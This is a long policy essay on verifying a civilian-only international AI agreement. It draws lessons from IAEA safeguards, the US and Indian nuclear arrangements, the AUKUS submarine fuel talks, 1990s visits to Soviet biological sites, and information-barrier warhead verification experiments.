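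The strongest argument for treating China differently is that its companies are less able to refuse government demands. Anthropic could tell the Pentagon that it would not accept certain uses of Claude, argue its case in public and sue when the government retaliated. A Chinese company that took the same position would have far less protection from the courts or the press. Outsiders have also learned much about the American contracts from lawsuits, leaks and requests for documents, while the Chinese evidence comes largely from procurement notices that officials can stop publishing.

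A company's ability to refuse the military gives an inspector only limited assurance, though. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic within months, and its agreements with other companies raise much the same doubt that American officials raise about China. A Chinese evaluator who tests a model from OpenAI or Google has good reason to assume that the American military has, or could soon have, a copy. Military-civil fusion makes it less likely that a Chinese company could resist or disclose a transfer to the military, but it does not make the transfer itself easier than it is in the United States.

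An agreement to exchange access only to civilian models would give China more than it gave the United States, unless Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and examine them without permission from Beijing, as American government evaluators did in 2025, but Chinese evaluators cannot do the same with the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic. American negotiators would probably want something further in return, and they most lack information about Chinese military systems.

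## Nuclear inspections limited to civilian facilities

States have long let foreign inspectors into civilian nuclear sites while keeping military ones closed. The IAEA inspects some civilian sites in the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT): the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. It also inspects many of India's power reactors, and it is negotiating with Australia over fuel for submarines. Each arrangement excludes military activity differently, and inspectors learn more about the excluded activity under some arrangements than under others.

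### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

A state under nuclear safeguards divides its plants into "material balance areas" and records the nuclear material that enters or leaves each one. From time to time the operator measures everything in the area, and IAEA inspectors check the records and measure a sample themselves. They then calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (B + R) − (S + E)

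B is the stock at the beginning, R is what the area received, S is what it shipped, and E is the stock at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 990 kg and finishes with 207 kg. It should have 210 kg left, so 3 kg is missing.

The missing 3 kg may not have been stolen, because plutonium sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement has some error. Under the American agreement, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the agency therefore gives its technical conclusion as the amount unaccounted for and the limits of accuracy. It judges such amounts against a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for a first bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. If the plant could measure its 1,000 kg only to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 10 kg, enough to hide the loss of a significant quantity. Inspectors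 therefore also seal containers and install cameras in storage areas, to make it harder to move material unnoticed between measurements.

Inspectors can use accounting to confirm that a declaration is correct, but not to find a plant that nobody declared. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) reports that, before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq did some of its secret weapons work near declared sites that the IAEA was inspecting. The agency's members responded in 1997 with a model additional protocol. States that accept it declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples, which can contain traces of secret work.

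Outside information still matters. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspections followed (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*).

### The voluntary offers of the nuclear-weapon states

The NPT obliges only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. During the negotiations in 1967, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to this. They feared inspections would disrupt their plants and expose trade secrets while American and British competitors faced neither problem, according to the State Department history in the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. On 2 December President Lyndon Johnson offered to open all American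 nuclear activities to the IAEA, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later, and the two offers helped persuade West Germany and Japan to accept the treaty.

Inspections of American civilian facilities were meant to show that American companies would carry the same burden as their foreign competitors. Nobody expected them to reveal anything about American weapons, which the United States openly had. Their purpose also affected which sites inspectors chose. The United States and Britain had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states together, and inspecting every one would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget. Australia proposed full inspections only at facilities with advanced designs or in sensitive areas of international competition. The agency adopted these criteria, whereas it would have started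 with the material most useful for bombs if it had been looking for diverted plutonium.

The American agreement (IAEA document INFCIRC/288) came into force in 1980. The United States alone decides which facilities to list as eligible for inspection, and inspectors cannot challenge an omission. The IAEA chooses which of the listed facilities to inspect.

The United States can also take a facility off the list if the facility acquires a national security role, and it can move material from an inspected plant to an uninspected one, including a weapons plant. Before it removes a plant under inspection, it normally has to notify the agency and state the quantity and composition of the material inside. The agency then knows how much material is no longer under inspection, but it has no right to follow that material.

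The IAEA words its yearly conclusions to allow for the withdrawal of material from inspection. For 2024 it reported that inspected material in the five nuclear-weapon states had either stayed in peaceful activities or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". This conclusion would still be true if some of the withdrawn material had been used in warheads.

About 300 American facilities were eligible for inspection in 2017, but the IAEA had inspected only about 20 since 1981, according to White-Horton and Lane, in *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*. By 2017, inspectors regularly visited just one site, a plutonium store at Savannah River in South Carolina. In the 1980s, they had gone mainly to power stations and fuel factories. They also had unannounced access to the centrifuge halls of an enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, from 1983 to 1985, which presumably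 gave them useful practice for similar plants in other countries.

The inspections gained another purpose in 1993, when President Bill Clinton offered to place under safeguards plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the military no longer needed. The agency then carried out more than 600 inspections at five Department of Energy facilities, meant to show that the United States was not putting the material back into weapons. Other countries could learn the minimum amount the United States had given up, but not how much remained. For that, they had to rely on what the government chose to publish, such as its 1996 statement that it held 99.5 tonnes of plutonium.

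### The national security exclusion in the American Additional Protocol

The United States signed its Additional Protocol in 1998, and it came into force in 2009. It contains the whole model text and two additions. One is a national security exclusion, which lets the United States refuse to apply the protocol wherever it decides that inspectors would gain access to activities, places or information "with direct national security significance". The other lets the United States admit inspectors to such places under restrictions, a practice called managed access. Officials may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, let only individual inspectors into part of a site.

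According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the United States has "sole discretion" in applying the exclusion, and the department concerned makes the decision. The Department of Energy, for example, judges whether the IAEA may have access to the department's own secret activities. Even some activities at sites in the civilian nuclear programme stay undeclared, and the committee reports that the IAEA "knows and accepts" this.

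The exclusion also means that an undeclared military site could not make the American declaration incomplete. Inspectors can normally ask for access to settle doubts about whether a declaration is correct and complete, but the United States told the agency that it expected such doubts to concern only the civilian activities it had declared.

The tightest restrictions apply to environmental sampling, which is among the best ways to find undeclared nuclear work. A swab from a wall can pick up particles of enriched uranium long after the equipment has been removed. The committee expected the government to bar sampling at current and former weapons production sites. The U.S. Code's *Application of national security exclusion to location-specific environmental sampling* goes further by forbidding sampling at any specific site in the country unless the president first reports to Congress that certain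 conditions hold. One condition is that the sampling is necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to detect undeclared activities in a state without nuclear weapons.

That condition was compatible with the committee's reason for supporting the protocol, which was to set an example for other states. The committee wrote that there was "little, therefore, for the IAEA to discover here", since the United States was entitled to have nuclear weapons. It also reported that the American signature had been a significant factor in many states' early decisions to accept the protocol. By March 2004, 81 states had signed.

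A civilian-only AI agreement modeled on this arrangement could do some good. If American companies accepted foreign evaluators, European or Asian companies would find it harder to argue that testing put them at a disadvantage, and evaluators would gain experience with the most advanced commercial models. But Moscow never learned from the voluntary offers how many missiles Washington had. The two governments used separate treaties for that, including the START agreements, which had their own inspectors. Officials who offered a civilian-only AI agreement as reassurance about military systems would be using the American nuclear model for a purpose it was not designed to serve.

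### India's separation plan

India tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998 and never joined the NPT, so most suppliers would not sell it nuclear fuel or reactors. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed that India would separate its civilian and military facilities and open the civilian ones to IAEA inspection. In return, the United States would work to reopen nuclear trade with India.

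India published its separation plan in March 2006. The plan would place 14 of India's 22 power reactors, including those under construction, under nuclear safeguards by 2014. Four of the 14 already had safeguards, and two that Russia was helping to build would have had them anyway, so the plan extended safeguards to eight more. The remaining eight power reactors stayed outside safeguards, as did the reactors that made plutonium for weapons and the fast breeder programme, whose reactors can produce more plutonium than they use. India also kept the sole right to decide whether any future reactor was civilian.

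India accepted a stricter boundary than the United States had in one respect. A reactor that India has opened to inspectors is supposed to stay open, so the IAEA's yearly conclusion for India does not mention withdrawals. An Indian critic writing for CLAWS (2010), a military think tank in New Delhi, complained that the deal gave India "no right to withdraw from its obligations".

Opponents of the deal were more worried about uranium that inspectors would never see. *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) examined whether the separation plan would let India make weapons material faster. Its two Pakistani and two Indian authors pointed out that India was short of uranium. It mined less than 300 tonnes a year, at most two-thirds of what its power reactors and weapons programme together needed, and was using up old stocks. If India could import fuel for the reactors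 it opened to inspectors, it could use its own uranium in the others.

The amount of uranium matters because weapon-grade plutonium takes so much of it. More than 90 per cent of such plutonium is the isotope plutonium-239, as slides by Rajaraman, one of the four authors, explain. To get it, operators have to remove the fuel early, before too much of the plutonium-239 turns into other isotopes. This wastes most of the energy in the fuel. A reactor's yearly demand for uranium is:

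U = P × 365 × f / b

P is the reactor's heat output in megawatts, f is the fraction of the year it runs at full power, and b is the burn-up, the energy taken from each tonne of fuel. India's standard reactor of that time produced 220 megawatts of electricity from about 750 megawatts of heat. If it runs at full power for three-quarters of the year at the normal burn-up of about 6,700 megawatt-days per tonne, it needs about 31 tonnes of uranium a year. At 1,000 megawatt-days per tonne, a typical figure for weapon-grade production, it needs about 205 tonnes.

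Eight reactors running normally need a total of about 245 tonnes of uranium. Importing that much would free more than enough Indian uranium to run one uninspected power reactor for weapons. India's existing weapons reactors make about 30 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year. Mian and colleagues calculated that its uninspected power reactors could make up to 200 kg a year, enough for 40 warheads at 5 kg each. They assumed that India would want to do this and that its refuelling machines could handle nearly seven times the usual amount of fuel. They also estimated that the first large breeder reactor, which India planned to finish in 2010, could make about 130 kg a year.

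Defenders of the deal disputed the relevance of the arithmetic more than the arithmetic itself. Ashley Tellis, who advised the State Department during the negotiations, argued in 2006 that India had enough uranium in the ground for a far larger arsenal than it had chosen to build, and that the shortage came from slow mining and milling. On this view, politics limited the arsenal and imports would not change that. Other supporters thought a stronger India was worth the risk. The Arms Control Association quotes an American official as saying that the wider partnership aimed to help India become a major power, and that Washington understood the military implications. But Robert Einhorn, a former American non-proliferation official, told Congress in 2006 that the deal left India with "complete freedom to continue and expand" its production of weapons material, in testimony published by CSIS,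 a Washington think tank.

The later evidence mostly favours the defenders. Mian and colleagues estimated that India had about 500 kg of weapon-grade plutonium in 2006. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, the independent expert group for which they had prepared their study, estimated that the stock was about 700 kg by the early 2020s, an average increase of little more than 10 kg a year. India shut down CIRUS, the smaller of its two weapons reactors, in 2010, and the breeder reactor was still not running in 2024. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that India's warheads increased from about 50 in 2006 to about 180 in early 2025, but 700 kg of plutonium is enough for about that many at about 4 kg each.

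These plutonium estimates rest largely on what the known weapons reactors can produce. If India had also secretly used a power reactor, the estimates might not include that plutonium, because outsiders can't inspect the eight excluded reactors. Mian and colleagues were also describing what India could do, so they can still be right even though India apparently didn't do it.

The number and power of the reactors India left out of inspections were largely public, so outsiders could calculate the most plutonium these reactors could produce. Pakistan, which had the most reason to worry, could plan for that figure even though the IAEA had no right to challenge India's list of civilian facilities.

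### Paragraph 14 and the AUKUS submarines

The NPT forbids states without nuclear weapons from making nuclear explosives, but it does not forbid every military use of nuclear material. For example, these states may use it to fuel submarine reactors. Diplomats allowed for states that might want such reactors when they drafted the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), also known as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 14 lets a state take material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty permits.

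The state must first make an arrangement with the agency. Safeguards stop only while the material is in military use and resume when it returns to peaceful use. Until then, the state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards. The agency agrees to the timing, procedures and reporting, but it does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

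No state has used paragraph 14. Australia intends to be the first, under its AUKUS partnership with Britain and the United States. It plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones carrying conventional weapons, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026). Its partners would supply the reactors as complete, welded units (IAEA, 2024). Anyone who wanted the uranium would have to cut a unit open, which would put the submarine out of service, and would then need processing plants that Australia does not have.

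The main concern is the fuel. In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Safeguards*, Rauf (2026) counts three states without nuclear weapons that now want nuclear-powered submarines: Australia, Brazil and South Korea. He expects their programmes to involve several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium, some of it low-enriched and some weapons-grade at 93 to 97.3 per cent uranium-235. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, so one tonne of the weapons-grade fuel contains nearly 40 significant quantities. A reactor may also stay in its submarine for three decades, much of that time at sea. Inspectors could count the sealed units on delivery and at retirement, but they would have much less evidence in between unless they had equipment that could check a reactor without revealing its design.

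Under paragraph 14, a state cannot set the limits of inspection alone. Australia needs the agency's agreement and has a strong reason to get it. According to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, the AUKUS partners' treaty, in force since 17 January 2025, allows Britain and the United States to transfer nuclear material only after Australia and the agency have an arrangement in place. The agency can therefore settle, before any fuel arrives, what it will be able to check.

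Australia reported in June 2026 that its consultations with the IAEA were continuing. On 10 September a British diplomat told the agency's Board of Governors that an arrangement would come to the board for "appropriate action" once Australia and the IAEA secretariat had agreed on it, according to FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). That wording does not specify whether the board must approve the arrangement or may simply note it. The diplomat was responding to China, which disputes the legitimacy of the plan and has repeatedly put it on the board's agenda. The AUKUS governments say that the NPT permits transfers at any level of enrichment if they are not for weapons and follow the relevant safeguards obligations, and that China is interfering in confidential technical talks.

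Australia's agreement will probably influence what other states ask for. Brazil is negotiating under a similar article of its own safeguards agreement, and its case may be harder because it intends to make its own fuel. The IAEA can compare Australia's figures with what Britain and the United States shipped, but for Brazil the IAEA would have to rely on its own accounting at the enrichment plants. According to InDepthNews, Donald Trump announced in October 2025 that South Korea would build nuclear submarines at a shipyard in Philadelphia. The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, welcomed South Korea's commitment to its non-proliferation obligations in November 2026.

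### What changes when the material can be copied

Wasil and colleagues studied the IAEA and four other arms control and export regimes for lessons about AI, and concluded that an international agreement on AI would probably need effective verification. The IAEA's main method doesn't work for models because it depends on material being in only one place at a time. If a state moves a kilogram of plutonium from a civilian store to a weapons plant, an inspector may notice that the store is a kilogram short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing.

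The accounting formula can miss copies of a model. Suppose a company holds one approved model in January, receives no others, ships none and still holds one in December. The material unaccounted for is zero, even if the government made 50 copies in March.

An evaluator can confirm that the civilian model has not changed by checking its hash, a short string of characters computed from the model file. In practice, the hash changes if anyone alters a single number in the weights. If it matches the one from the last visit, the company still has the model that the evaluator tested. The IAEA's measurements of plutonium are never this exact. But the hash would be the same whether or not the army had a copy of the model.

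Limits on outgoing data are a rough equivalent of seals and cameras. The weights of a leading model are a very large file, so a company can watch for unusual transfers and may well catch a thief. The limits give a foreign evaluator much less assurance about a government that can order the company to hand over a disk. They also have to be in place from the start. If inspectors seal a plutonium store a year late, the seal still protects whatever is inside, but a single copy of the weights made before the limits began would defeat them permanently, because an army could make as many more copies as it has chips to run.

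The rules on withdrawal in paragraph 14 are a more useful precedent. An AI agreement could similarly require a government to report how many commercial models it had taken for military use, which versions, and whether anyone had trained them further, without saying what they were for. Foreign governments get no such list under NSPM-11. An evaluator could check part of the report against the developer's delivery records, much as the IAEA could check Australia's fuel against American and British shipments. But those records would not show copies that the military made afterwards, whereas Australia cannot duplicate a reactor core. Inspectors can also compare the fuel returned from a retired submarine with the fuel that left, but they would have to rely on a ministry's own report that it had deleted a model.

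Copying does help evaluators in one way, because test results for a civilian model largely carry over to unmodified copies, whereas inspectors learn nothing about a warhead's design from a sample of civilian plutonium. Models also go out of date quickly. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, but a better model may replace a leading one within a year. A military that relies on commercial models therefore has to keep adopting new ones, and an agreement that covered each new release would keep evaluators' knowledge of those models fairly current.

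India's case applies to AI better than the accounting does, with chips replacing uranium. A chip cannot use the same capacity to answer the public's questions and train a military model at the same time. If foreign suppliers provided the chips for a country's inspected data centres, its government could send more of its other chips to the uninspected ones and still pass every inspection. A rival could estimate the worst case, as Mian and colleagues did for India, but it would need to know how many chips the uninspected data centres contained.

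## Visits to Soviet and Russian biological sites, 1991 to 1996

In January 1991, British and American officials visited four Soviet biological institutes that were civilian on paper. They already had good evidence that the institutes were developing weapons for the army. India's separation plan, by contrast, is based on the assumption that a reactor on the civilian list does civilian work. Russia later allowed more visits to non-military sites but never agreed terms for military ones, so the episode is a fairly close test of opening civilian sites first.

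The visitors were checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but permits defensive research. The ban has no national security exclusion, so it applies to militaries too. The convention has no inspectors. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the British draft provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it.

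### Biopreparat and the military laboratories

Soviet leaders approved a large expansion of their weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the convention. In 1973 they created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that also made ordinary civilian products. Leitenberg's *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (1996) reports that it had 18 institutes, 25,000 workers and 150 managers, who were officers on loan from the military. Biopreparat's customer was a directorate of the Defence Ministry. The ministry also had its own laboratories, chiefly at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

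Biopreparat hid its weapons work behind two cover stories, according to slides presented at the University of Maryland (2013) on Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's 2012 history of the programme. Local people heard that an institute did civilian work, which was true of about 15 per cent of it. Behind that was a second story, that the institute did secret defensive research. Only staff with the highest clearance officially knew about the weapons. At the virus institute in Koltsovo, that was 30 people out of 4,200, though many others probably guessed.

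In its first data exchange under the convention, in 1987, the Soviet Union listed five laboratories, all under the Defence Ministry. It declared the sites that a foreign government would suspect anyway and left out those it had disguised. The Biopreparat institutes came to light in 1989 through a later Soviet declaration and a defector.

### The visits of January 1991

The defector was Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and reached Britain in October 1989. On 14 May 1990, the American and British ambassadors in Moscow delivered a formal protest, as Hoffman (2010) recounts in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze replied that August. His talking points, headed *Biological weapons*, deny that the Soviet Union had any such weapons and offer visits to any facility the Americans had named.

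David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, described them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002). Before the first visit, the governments had to agree on how long visitors could stay, where each site's boundaries were, what visitors could record and which vaccinations they needed. The talks took months, and Soviet officials used the time to clean up the sites and prepare explanations.

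The joint team spent two weeks at institutes in Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad. Their hosts at Obolensk cited quarantine rules to keep them out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing airborne germs. The team did enter a steel chamber with no working light. Christopher Davis, a member of the team, says in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that when a colleague passed him a torch, a Soviet official grabbed it and would not let go. The inner door had heavy dents, which Davis attributed to explosive tests, while the hosts said workmen had hammered the door to make it fit.

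At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, although the Soviet Union's authorised stock of the virus was supposed to be in Moscow. Senior officials then contradicted the staff. In Leningrad, officials said that enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

These observations were stronger evidence against the civilian cover story than against the defensive one. A country that wants to protect its soldiers from airborne plague also needs test chambers, and the American army had some. The false explanations made the visitors more suspicious, but an official might also lie to protect a secret defensive programme. Pasechnik's account of what the rooms were for made the offensive explanation much more likely than the defensive one.

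Soviet officials made a return visit to four American sites, three of them military, in December 1991. They saw derelict lines for filling weapons at Pine Bluff in Arkansas and partly dismantled test chambers at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Both were left over from the programme that President Richard Nixon ended in 1969. The officials concluded, or at least claimed, that the United States had kept a capability in reserve. Davis believes that some of the delegation accepted the American explanation but that the hawks among them prevailed in Moscow.

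### What the 1992 statement promised

Boris Yeltsin admitted in January 1992 that there had been "a lag in implementing" the convention, and in April he banned further work that violated it. New information from defectors suggested that the work was continuing. In September, Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement that began the trilateral process.

Russia agreed to visits to "any non-military biological site at any time", with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews and recording, subject to the protection of commercial secrets (US State Department, *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control*, 1992). Comparable visits to American and British sites would follow. For military sites, the three governments agreed only to create a working group to address visits "on a reciprocal basis".

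Later accounts make the promise sound firmer. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that Russia had committed to allowing access to the Defence Ministry's facilities, and *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a pledge that Moscow failed to keep. American and British negotiators may well have understood it that way. But the statement set no date for a military visit and named no site, so Russia could keep discussing the terms without clearly breaking its promise.

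### The later visits to non-military sites

The first event under the statement was a Russian inquiry in November 1992 into Pasechnik's old institute. American and British observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry found nothing wrong, and the observers left frustrated by how superficial it had been and by the work the institute was still doing.

Visits to Pokrov and Berdsk followed in October 1993, and to Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. Each round covered four sites, and Russia insisted on defining a site by its legal boundaries. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that worried the visitors. Those organisations' buildings counted as separate sites, so the visitors could enter them only by giving up another site.

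Even so, the teams found signs of activity since 1975 at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, including large-scale production in hardened buildings, chambers for airborne tests and space for weapons-filling lines. Vaccine factories seldom need hardened buildings. The findings were stronger evidence of an offensive programme than the test chambers of 1991, because a defensive programme has little use for a filling line.

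The evidence may have been out of date, though. A hardened building shows what its designers intended, but it may have stood idle for years. In April 1994, American officials said that an offensive programme was still under way, relying largely on two more defectors. One of them reportedly said that secret work continued in parts of the sites that visitors had never entered. Leitenberg cites a newspaper for this, and nothing the visitors saw could confirm or refute it.

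### Reciprocity and commercial secrecy

Russian teams went to three American sites in February 1994 and a British one in March. Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its commercial secrets that it allowed the visits only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. At Vigo, Indiana, the Russians found equipment, plainly from the 1940s, for growing anthrax and filling weapons. In Liverpool they visited Evans Medical, which had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. Kelly thought the company easily showed that it had never done anything the convention banned.

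In April the newspaper *Izvestiya* and Radio Moscow accused Pfizer of making biological weapons and modernising old equipment to do so. The following year, Russian diplomats argued that American drug companies gave the US government a standby capacity to produce weapons, and cited this as a reason for delaying access to Russian military sites.

The Russian case had some merit. Inspections normally apply to both sides, and Russian negotiators asked for access to American military medical laboratories in other countries. They said that the lack of agreed rules had led the Americans and British to make false accusations, and they asked for definitions and procedures to be settled before anyone visited a military site. The Russians also had reasons to distrust American assurances. American spending on biological defence research had increased more than fivefold between 1980 and 1986. After 1969,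 the FBI and the US Army had used a double agent to persuade Soviet intelligence that the American biological weapons programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials about this deception and concluded that it had not affected their decisions.

The Americans and British believed that, of the three countries, only Russia had recently run an illegal programme, and that visits to investigate it need not be mutual. Kelly considered the demand for strict reciprocity a way of shifting attention from Russia, though he conceded that it kept the process going. The proposed "Rules of the Road" would have limited each visit to two days, kept visitors out of neighbouring buildings and required both sides to agree on the purpose beforehand. In London in April 1994, the Americans and British gave confidential accounts of their past programmes, but Russia did not. It presented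 one in Moscow that October, which the Americans and British found badly incomplete.

The American and British complaint is more convincing on the evidence. Russia could have asked for fair rules and still given a full account of a programme that its president had already admitted. Russia also demanded access to laboratories abroad, a subject the 1992 statement had not mentioned.

Russia agreed in principle in May 1995 to open military sites. The first visits were due in August but did not take place. The process ended with a letter from the Russian foreign minister to the American secretary of state in April 1996, which went unanswered. Kelly writes that by then the United States and Britain had other business with Russia that was more likely to succeed.

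### How much the civilian visits proved

Broadly, the visits exposed violations at nominally civilian sites because the Soviet Union had hidden military work there, but the visitors depended heavily on what they already knew. Without information from defectors, the same team might have found only a list of oddities. They chose the first four institutes because Pasechnik, a defector, knew them well. Ken Alibek, a second defector, had been deputy director of Biopreparat and had taken part in the 1991 visits on the Soviet side. He later confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the visitors. Kelly says that the visits bore out earlier intelligence but did not produce a "smoking gun".

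The visits did provide a way to check what defectors had said. Defectors may exaggerate or repeat rumours. Alibek, for example, had encouraged reports that the Soviet Union had a biological warhead for its intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found no evidence for them. Once Pasechnik's account had proved accurate at the sites the team saw, it was reasonable to give more weight to what he said about other sites.

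The visits could not establish what was happening in the military laboratories. Visitors could infer some things from what they saw. If a factory had room for filling lines, for example, the army probably wanted filled weapons. But Kelly judged that Biopreparat was at the periphery of the programme, and its staff knew little about how the military meant to use the weapons. By 2002, Western assessments still disagreed, with some holding that the programme was in operation and others that Russia could no longer revive it. Later, American and European aid for converting the civilian institutes gave outsiders much better access to them and assurance that their work was legitimate, but the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Zilinskas adds that under Vladimir Putin, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and now maintains that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

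Opening the military laboratories might not have settled the question either. The United States showed Soviet officials three of its former weapons sites, and some of the officials apparently remained unconvinced. With enough notice, Russia could have cleaned up Kirov as it had cleaned up Koltsovo. Still, Western governments knew where the military laboratories were, and they would have learned something about size and equipment even from a poor visit.

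### What would differ for AI

Military and civilian use are even harder to tell apart in AI models than they were in fermenters, because a visitor to an AI company would have less to find. The Soviet authorities had months to prepare Obolensk and still left dents in a steel door. A company that had trained a military copy of its model could delete it or move it to a classified network in an afternoon, and the computers would look the same as before. Logs and backups might remain, but the company controls them and could alter them.

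The 1992 statement also proposed that experts look for equipment or "excess capacity" that did not fit a site's stated purpose. That test worked quite well for a vaccine plant in a bunker. It would rarely work for a general-purpose model, because almost any ability fits such a model's purpose. The same weights can find software flaws for a bank and for a military hacking unit. Even a version with its refusals removed might have been made for government safety tests. Evaluators would probably need an insider to tell them which copies mattered, as Pasechnik did for the visitors to Leningrad.

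Military work at Berdsk violated the Biological Weapons Convention because the convention covered the army. An AI agreement limited to civilian systems would allow a company to train a model for its country's defence ministry, so an evaluator who discovered this work would not have found a violation.

Companies could also turn against an agreement that opened their laboratories while the military's stayed closed. Kelly thought the visits to Pfizer were unlikely to have harmed the company, but they alarmed the American drug industry. The industry's hostility contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a draft protocol for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. AI companies might object even more strongly because they have model weights to protect.

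## Checking secret warheads and secret models without revealing them

The visits to Soviet and Russian biological sites ended in 1996, with the governments still unable to agree on terms for entering military laboratories. That year the United States, Russia and the IAEA began working on a way to check parts of nuclear weapons without letting inspectors see them. If such a check can work, a government can refuse full access to a secret system without excluding it altogether.

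### The Trilateral Initiative

The nuclear project, known as the Trilateral Initiative, covered plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the two militaries no longer needed. Some of it was still in weapon components, whose shape and composition are secret. The governments could have converted these components into an unclassified form, which IAEA inspectors could then have measured in much the usual way, but conversion was slow and expensive. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, warned in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that decades might pass before inspectors could start. The two countries had each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapon plutonium, and he expected the processing alone to take about 20 years.

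Every measurement method the technical experts could think of, including those the IAEA uses in states without nuclear weapons, could reveal design secrets if inspectors saw the raw readings. The experts therefore chose to put the readings behind an information barrier and show inspectors only how the readings compared with unclassified reference values. For plutonium, the equipment would check whether the metal was present, which isotopes it contained and how much there was, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014).

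Each government would still have chosen what to submit, as under the voluntary offers, but it could not have taken the material back, and inspections would have been compulsory. The IAEA would have known that the submitted plutonium was no longer available for weapons, but not how much plutonium the weapons programmes had kept.

In 2002 new administrations in Washington and Moscow declared the project a success and ended it. They left each state to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, and neither did. Scientists kept working on the equipment and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

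### Inside an information barrier

Britain and Norway built a simpler device in a joint project that began in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons and is not allowed to learn how to make them, so the designers had to work without secret information.

The host brings out a container that stays sealed throughout the inspection. A detector outside it records the gamma rays that come through the container wall. Plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 give off gamma rays of different energies, so the electronics can calculate the ratio of one to the other. They compare this ratio with a threshold the two governments agreed on beforehand. A green light means the ratio is above the threshold, and a red light means it is not. The device then deletes the readings.

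If the threshold is ten to one, for example, the light turns green for plutonium that is 94 per cent plutonium-239 and 6 per cent plutonium-240, a ratio of nearly 16 to one. It turns red for plutonium from a power reactor, which might contain 60 per cent of the first isotope and 25 per cent of the second, a ratio of only 2.4 to one. An inspector who sees green learns that the ratio is above ten to one but not the exact figure, which may be a military secret.

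Engineers tested the device on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that by then it could confirm the presence of weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. The British and Norwegian governments still described it as a research tool, and they had yet to work out how to interpret a result from an unknown object in a working weapons facility.

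### The exercises with make-believe bombs

In June 2009 Britain and Norway rehearsed a whole inspection in Norway, with their roles reversed. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling one of its "Odin" bombs, and Britain played "Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons and sent the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. The inspectors used an early version of the information barrier four times, and it confirmed the material each time.

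Between measurements, the two teams relied on seals to show that nobody had opened a container or a room. They mixed glitter into glue, spread it on each seal and photographed the random pattern, which a cheat would find very hard to copy. But some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts, and some could have taken measurements unsupervised. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) reports that both teams nevertheless finished with high confidence that they had met their obligations.

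The inspectors could follow the object through the building, but they could not show that it had started out as an Odin bomb. The two governments call this the "initialization problem". A plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium could turn the light green just as a warhead would, so Torland could have dismantled a dummy and kept the bomb. The inspectors also had documents about the bomb's history, but Torland had supplied them.

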